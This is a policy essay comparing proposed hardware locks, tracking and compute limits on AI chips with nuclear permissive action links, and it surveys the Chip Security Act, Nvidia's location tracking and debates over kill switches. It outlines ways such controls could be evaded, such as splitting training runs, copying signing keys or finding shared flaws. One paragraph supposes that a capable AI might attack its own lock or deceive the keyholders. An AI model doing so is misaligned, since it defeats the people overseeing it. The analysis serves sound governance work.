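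Even a simple limit on the computing used to train a model would require the processors to work together. Suppose that the limit is 10^26 operations and that a company has 20,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would do 10^19 operations a second and reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, but no single chip would come near it. The company might also train the model for 60 days, save it, and then resume for another 60 days as if starting a new project. Each run would stay well under the limit, although the total would exceed it. To catch this, the processors would have to add up their work and attach a signed running total to the saved model.

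Petrie and colleagues left open whether the chip's owner alone, a group of states, or someone in between would set the rules. They wanted the whole design to be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. This would address the fear Pakistani officials had about American PALs, that a foreign lock might hide a kill switch. The governments would also have to monitor the supply chain, because a manufacturer could build something different from the design they had inspected.

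If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It could also permanently ruin the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensors that trigger this would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could set them off remotely. In nuclear terms, the device would have active protection but no command disablement.

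But the design allows for a slower off-switch. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received a software update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Whoever issued the updates could then stop all the chips within three months by withholding the next one. Unlike blowing fuses, this would be reversible, because a later update could start the chips again.

Some of the parts already exist. AI chips with "confidential computing" can encrypt data in hardware and offer some ways to verify what they are running. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, these features did not yet work across several chips at once, though Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had suggested its next generation would. The researchers were confident that some version of the flexHEG was feasible, but thought early versions might have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

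### Commands that come with a proof

A flexHEG could measure what a chip was doing and stop the chip when it reached a limit. The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed would instead require a proof before the program started, and that proof would have to address everything the program might do that the rule covers.

The more practical method depends on the rule. A processor can count operations without analyzing the program, so enforcing a limit on computation requires no proof. Counting does not help with a rule such as "never send this data outside the building", because the first violation may do all the harm. A proof could rule out that violation in advance, but only if someone could state the rule exactly and prove that a large program obeyed it.

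### How the proposals compare with nuclear controls

None of the four proposals corresponds to a single nuclear device. The table compares them with the four main parts of nuclear use control.

| Proposal | Coded lock | Environmental sensor | Two-person rule | Disablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared votes | Yes, digital approvals start the run | No | Yes, but with organizations instead of individuals | No |
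| Expiring licences | Yes, but someone has to keep renewing the code | Only if the licence depends on where the chip is or what it does | Only if several parties must sign | Temporary, until the licence is renewed |
| FlexHEG | Yes, for licences and rule changes | Yes, it can monitor the chip's work and approximate location | Optional | Yes, it wipes its keys and can ruin the chip |
| Proof-checking hardware | No, a valid proof replaces the code | Partly, because it examines the planned action but not what really happens | No | Yes, it erases its keys |

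The flexHEG is the only design that could combine all four functions, but combining them is also a weakness. Sandia kept its coded locks and safety devices separate. In a flexHEG, one guarantee processor would check licences, monitor the chip's work and count votes, so a single software flaw could defeat all three functions. The tamper sensors would still work, but they would not react to an attacker who got in through the software.

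### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China and other restricted countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would require exporters to use security mechanisms, "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers", according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A legal attestation is a formal statement, for instance that a chip is where it should be.

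Earlier drafts were stricter. A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would have required a mechanism that allows "location verification" for every covered chip sent abroad. The March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods. If the department allowed it, a company could comply through audits alone, without adding new hardware to its chips.

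Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, compared the two main versions of the bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and found that the deadlines had become longer:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Companies must report suspected smuggling or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
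| The government finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| The government requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If Congress passed the March version in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be required until late 2030, if ever. The deadlines are upper limits, so the department could act sooner. Rehman also objected that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence.

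These basic requirements would not make a smuggled chip stop working. The bill would speed up detection but, unlike a nuclear lock, would not delay unauthorised use. American troops might retake a stolen warhead, but officials are unlikely to recover a chip from a data centre in China. Officials can punish the people who sent it there and refuse them further export licences. The Congressional Budget Office expected very few additional people to face penalties, and estimated that the department would need only ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

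### The defence bill negotiations

In July 2026, supporters of the Chip Security Act moved to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They moved to include it with two other measures aimed at China, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips and of the machines that make them. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the United States and China.

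Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). But one advocate of the measures told Marketplace that day that there was at most a 65 percent chance of at least a couple of them passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

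As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the final text was still expected within days. The negotiators may have changed the choice of methods or the deadlines since March.

### Tracking that is already in use

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has reportedly also made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

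Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It uses data about the server and signal travel times to assess whether a chip is in an authorized place. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement for neoclouds will start, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

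Signal delay is useful evidence of a chip's location because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer sends a chip a random number and gets a signed reply three milliseconds later, the signals can have travelled at most about 900 kilometres there and back, so the chip cannot be more than about 450 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because signals in real networks are slower than light. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer.

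A location check is reliable only if the chip's signing key never leaves the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could move the chip to another country and leave a cheap computer in the approved data centre to respond in its place. Secure location checks therefore need some of the same protection against tampering as a lock.

The method is also imprecise. Voltgrid News cited an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from another in the same city. At the speed of light, 20 miles adds only about a fifth of a millisecond to the round trip.

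A location check could become a lock if the chip would not run without a recent reply from a trusted computer nearby. Petrie and colleagues listed this as a possible use of a flexHEG. The lock would work somewhat like an environmental sensing device, except that the chip would depend on an outside message, so a network failure could stop a chip that had never moved.

### What the industry accepts and opposes

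According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Chip companies still opposed the bill. Rehman suspected that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, had lengthened the deadlines, but offered no evidence.

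Nvidia has objected most strongly in public to devices that could turn a chip off. In an August 2025 blog post, it argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is consistent with what it reportedly told Foster, because a faulty or hacked kill switch could shut down a customer's data centre, whereas a tracker that fails gives a wrong location. Nvidia's new requirement suggests that it will now accept tracking, at least through its own software, but does not show that it would accept an expiring licence or a flexHEG.

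A separate bill from July 2026 proposes powers to shut down large AI models. A legal power to order a shutdown is not a lock, because a company's staff would still have to carry out the order. If they could not or would not, officials would need another way to stop the machines, such as cutting off the electricity or letting an operating licence expire.

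## Where does the comparison with AI hardware hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for a government that owns its AI chips and wants them locked. It is weakest for chips sold abroad, whose owners may resent the lock and can try to defeat it in private. Most current proposals concern chips that companies sell.

### Does the owner want the lock?

The United States owned every warhead it fitted with a PAL, including those it kept in Europe for allied forces. The lock restrained American troops and foreign soldiers who had no legal claim to the weapon. An AI chip usually belongs to a company that paid tens of thousands of dollars for it and wants to use it freely. Castro objected in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that controls built into chips would add no value for customers and make American chips less competitive.

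That is too sweeping, because a data centre would benefit if stolen chips stopped working, and a company that has to prove something to a rival or a regulator needs hardware that both sides trust. A cloud company that rents out chips still owns them, just as the United States still owned the warheads on allied aircraft, so it can set conditions that a seller would struggle to enforce.

The closest match to the nuclear case would be a government running its own AI project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed safeguards in case the US government took over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). They included a board with binding authority over the training of new models, and emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff could start. A lock on the project's chips could enforce the board's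 decisions, much as a PAL enforces the President's. But she suggested hardware mechanisms only for verifying international agreements. A project racing a foreign rival might also resist a lock on its own chips, as the Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its weapons.

### Is there one dangerous function to lock?

A nuclear weapon has one dangerous function, and a PAL blocks a circuit needed for that function. AI has no such circuit. Klyman and Piliero pointed out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that no particular "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

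Supporters of chip locks reply that a lock can limit scale instead of purpose. Leading AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A lock could, for example, let chips exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, which would leave small numbers of chips usable for any purpose. Even Castro, who rejected remote off-switches, considered the think tank RAND's version of this idea much less controversial.

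Scale is an imprecise measure of danger, however. Many large computations are harmless, and some dangerous ones are too small for any limit on cluster size to prevent. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cited an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

AI models are also easy to copy. A thief who defeats the lock on one warhead can cause one explosion, but a developer who evades the lock for one training run can publish the finished model for others to copy, and a lock on training cannot undo the release.

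### Ten million locks

There are far more AI chips than warheads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each device has a one in a million chance per year of someone bypassing its lock. The expected number of failures per year is the number of devices multiplied by that chance. The last column of the table assumes that failures are independent.

| Devices | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
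|---|---|---|
| 10,000 warheads | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million chips | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 20 million chips | 20 | Virtually certain |

The last row is the most realistic for chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, though most of its estimates for particular chips have a range of about a factor of two. The total has grown since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it supplies to Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. To keep expected failures among 20 million chips as low as among 10,000 warheads, the chance of bypassing each chip's lock would have to be one in two billion per year.

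But one failed lock matters much less on a chip than on a warhead. An unlocked warhead could destroy a city, while 20 unlocked chips are far too few to train a leading model. If 20 locks failed each year, even a buyer who could collect every unlocked chip would need 1,000 years to collect 20,000.

A flaw shared by many chips is much more dangerous. Nvidia made about half of the 20 million, so suppose 10 million chips have the same lock, and each year someone has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way past all of them. The average is then 10,000 unlocked chips a year, a thousand times the ten expected from independent failures. The actual number would be zero in almost every year, but it could be 10 million in the year someone found the flaw.

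Warheads share designs, as chips do, but a thief who learns how to defeat the lock on one warhead still has to steal the next. Chip owners already have the chips and could get the method over the internet. Designers could limit the damage by using several different locks, as Sandia used different mechanisms for its two strong links. They could also fix some flaws with software updates, but a flaw in the silicon would remain until the owner replaced the chip.

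Chips already in use have no such locks. Gomes argued that this is tolerable if every new chip has one, and compared the transition to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. The chip market's growth supports this argument, because the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, roughly half of all the computing power ever sold would be locked after nine months, and about 94 percent after three years. By comparison, fitting locks to the nuclear weapons in Europe took about 14 years.

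The older chips would still exist, though, and not every manufacturer would have to comply. Huawei, which has its own manufacturing chain in China, made about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

### Is it enough to make evasion expensive?

Gomes compared hardware controls to door locks, which don't stop every burglar but make burglary harder. This argument works better for chips than for warheads, because a nuclear lock has to stop every thief, while a chip lock meant to prevent large unauthorized clusters can fail many times without much harm.

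Suppose a specialist needs two days to defeat each lock. Unlocking 100 chips would take 200 working days, which a small team could manage in a few months. Unlocking 100,000 would take about 800 years of work, or six months for 1,600 specialists. The resulting cluster would also be hard to hide. At about 1,000 watts per chip, and roughly as much again for cooling and other equipment, it would draw around 200 megawatts. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

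This argument depends on the attacker having to repeat the work for every chip. If the bypass were a piece of software, the first chip might take a year and each of the others a few minutes. Designers would therefore need to make sure that breaking one chip did not help with the next, for example by giving each chip its own secret key. The reasoning is the same as for giving each batch of warheads its own code.

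Even if an attacker had to pay to bypass the lock on every chip, the cost might be too low to deter them. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. A $5,000 bypass would add about 15 percent, which a government or a large company might gladly pay. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That is enough computing power for several large clusters, so the lock would have to deter well-funded organizations.

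### Machines that run all day

A nuclear weapon may spend decades in storage without anyone needing to use it. AI chips run around the clock, so a lock that wrongly stayed shut would cause trouble much more often.

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip's lock wrongly stops the chip once every ten years on average. The company should expect about 550 stoppages, or more than five a day. Each one might halt the whole run until engineers replaced the chip and restarted from the last saved copy of the model. For the company to expect only about one stoppage per run, each lock would have to average about 5,500 years between mistakes.

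Gomes proposed that a chip which missed a compliance check should lose some capability rather than shut down completely. Chips could also check a stored licence without a network connection, so a brief outage would not affect them. This would reduce the harm from mistakes, although one slow chip in a cluster can delay the others.

Constant use also has advantages. Operators soon notice a faulty lock on a busy chip, but a faulty PAL might go unnoticed until a crew needed the weapon. An expiring licence would also relock the chip automatically, whereas Simmons never found an effective way to relock nuclear weapons that crews had already unlocked.

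### Who would recover a stolen chip?

Troops would try to retake a stolen warhead, but no equivalent force exists to recover smuggled chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has such limited resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Officials also often don't know where to look. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) wrote of advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go".

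If nobody recovers a stolen chip, its new owner has unlimited time to defeat the lock. But a chip's value falls much faster than a warhead's. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A lock that held for four years would therefore outlast a typical leading chip's use in frontier training. After defeating the lock, the new owner could still use the chip for less demanding work, such as running a model that someone else had trained.

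Nobody knows whether a chip lock could hold that long against a well-equipped laboratory. Repeated failures are also cheaper for a chip thief than for someone who steals nuclear weapons. Even if each failed attempt ruined a chip, 20 attempts would cost $680,000 at $34,000 a chip, while a cluster of 10,000 chips costs $340 million. An attacker could also buy chips to practice on legally, which nobody could do with nuclear weapons.

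### When the attacker has a capable AI

AI tools make it easier to search for weaknesses. PostQuantum.com reported that in September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring large numbers. Some digital signatures rely on the difficulty of this problem for their security. The following month, The Next Web reported emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models.

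The factoring record is less of a concern for chip locks, because designers can choose longer keys or a different kind of signature. The PHP flaws are more relevant, since a chip lock also relies on software, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker bypass the lock without breaking its cryptography.

Defenders can use the same tools, and they can start before the chip goes on sale. A lock's software could be much smaller than PHP, and so easier to check. However, defenders have to find every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. AI would probably help attackers less against an old nuclear lock, because they would still have to steal the weapon and work on its parts by hand.

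Unlike a warhead, a capable AI system might attack its own lock, either by looking for flaws in the software that supervises it or by deceiving the people who hold the keys. Proof-checking hardware has an advantage here, because even a very capable system cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. The system could still exploit a badly written rule or a gap in the wiring.

### Who would accept a foreign off-switch?

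A government that disables one of its captured warheads loses a single weapon, whereas disabling a company's chips could stop services that the company's customers depend on. *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, applies Nvidia's worry about hackers to the tracking bill.

The two sides also disagree about what the bill says. According to that article, the bill would direct officials to assess further mechanisms, including a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill does not require anything that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The two accounts may describe different versions, or the bill could tell officials to study a kill switch without requiring one.

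The fear of an American off-switch grew in June 2026, after an incident that involved no hardware lock. The US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government imposed the order on 12 June and lifted it on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order also cut off Americans, which shows that a blunt control can harm people it wasn't aimed at even when it works.

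America's allies arrived at the G7 summit that month unsettled, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to play down the idea of a kill switch. His cable read, "There is no government 'magic button,'" as quoted in Stanciuc's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). The denial would be harder to believe if American chips contained a remote off-switch.

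*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) calls the fears overblown because Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. The F-35 fighter is a similar case. It has no secret kill switch, but the foreign air forces that fly it depend on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence, as Kellerman explained in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. A lock on chips would still give Washington a new power, because an export ban stops future sales, while a remote off-switch could also disable chips a customer had already bought.

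Kellerman called chip tracking combined with remote disablement an enormous transfer of power to the United States. He drew on the idea of "weaponized interdependence", in which a country that controls a central point in a network uses it to coerce others. American companies dominate the design of AI chips, so a feature the US government required in them would reach most of the world. Castro pointed out that American officials object when China might have similar power over cars and port cranes in the United States.

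Shared control could answer part of this objection. Petrie and colleagues allowed for a group of states to set the rules for their device, and Gomes suggested that bodies such as the African Union could run their own compliance checks. A design could also require several countries to approve any shutdown, which would apply the two-person rule to disabling a chip. That would guard against coercion by one government, but it would make a shutdown slower and easier to block in an emergency.

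### Could chip makers and buyers be won over?

The armed services eventually accepted PALs partly because locked weapons were easier to disperse. Supporters of the Chip Security Act offer chip makers a similar bargain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that if American officials could verify where chips were, they could approve more exports with less fear of smuggling. Without verification, officials would have to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser rules, which help smugglers.

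Chip makers have accepted conditions in return for sales before. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, according to Gomes. But the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the tracking bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

The package before Congress in December 2026 offered the companies a poor version of this bargain. According to Faisal, it would combine chip tracking with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. Chip makers would take on the new burden and also lose potential sales. They might still gain if tracking made officials more willing to approve sales to countries from which smugglers now divert chips.

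Buyers have less reason to agree. A customer who could not otherwise get American chips might accept tracking, but one who can already buy them freely would gain nothing from it. According to Reiners, the European Union's top digital official asked Washington in mid-2026 for guaranteed access to American AI technology and got nothing. Reiners thought the United States should offer such a guarantee. That would give buyers something in return for accepting a lock, but after the June shutdown they might want more than a promise.

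If the terms are bad enough, buyers may look for other suppliers. Europe can't easily replace American chips. It aims to have 20 percent of global chip manufacturing by 2030 but is on course for less than 12 percent, according to Kellerman. Chinese suppliers are the more likely alternative. If enough buyers switched to them, the American locks would cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

### Would a rival want the same lock?

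Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too. Klyman and Piliero quoted him with approval, although they think the nuclear analogy misleads more than it helps. They argued that private companies lead AI development and that finished models spread easily. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments produced two.

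These objections are strongest against attempts to stop AI from spreading at all, as treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. They are weaker against locks on large clusters, because Klyman and Piliero accepted that governments can control who has enough computing power to build the most advanced models. But they doubted that anyone could stop people from misusing or copying a model once it existed, so they preferred agreements about behaviour. For example, the United States and China could warn each other before large training runs. They based this idea on a Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies that required notice of dangerous manoeuvres.

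Matheny's comparison has a different problem, which is that a PAL does not weaken the country that installs it. The weapon is just as powerful when the country's leaders order its use, and they have more control over it the rest of the time. A country can therefore benefit from locking its own weapons even if its rivals do not. A lock that protected a government's AI systems from theft or rogue staff would have the same advantage.

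A limit on AI training differs from a permissive action link because it restricts what a country can build even when its leaders want to build it. A government would probably accept such a limit only if its rivals did too and it could check that they were complying. Chips that let governments verify how much computing has been done on them may therefore be more useful to rivals than chips that someone else can switch off.
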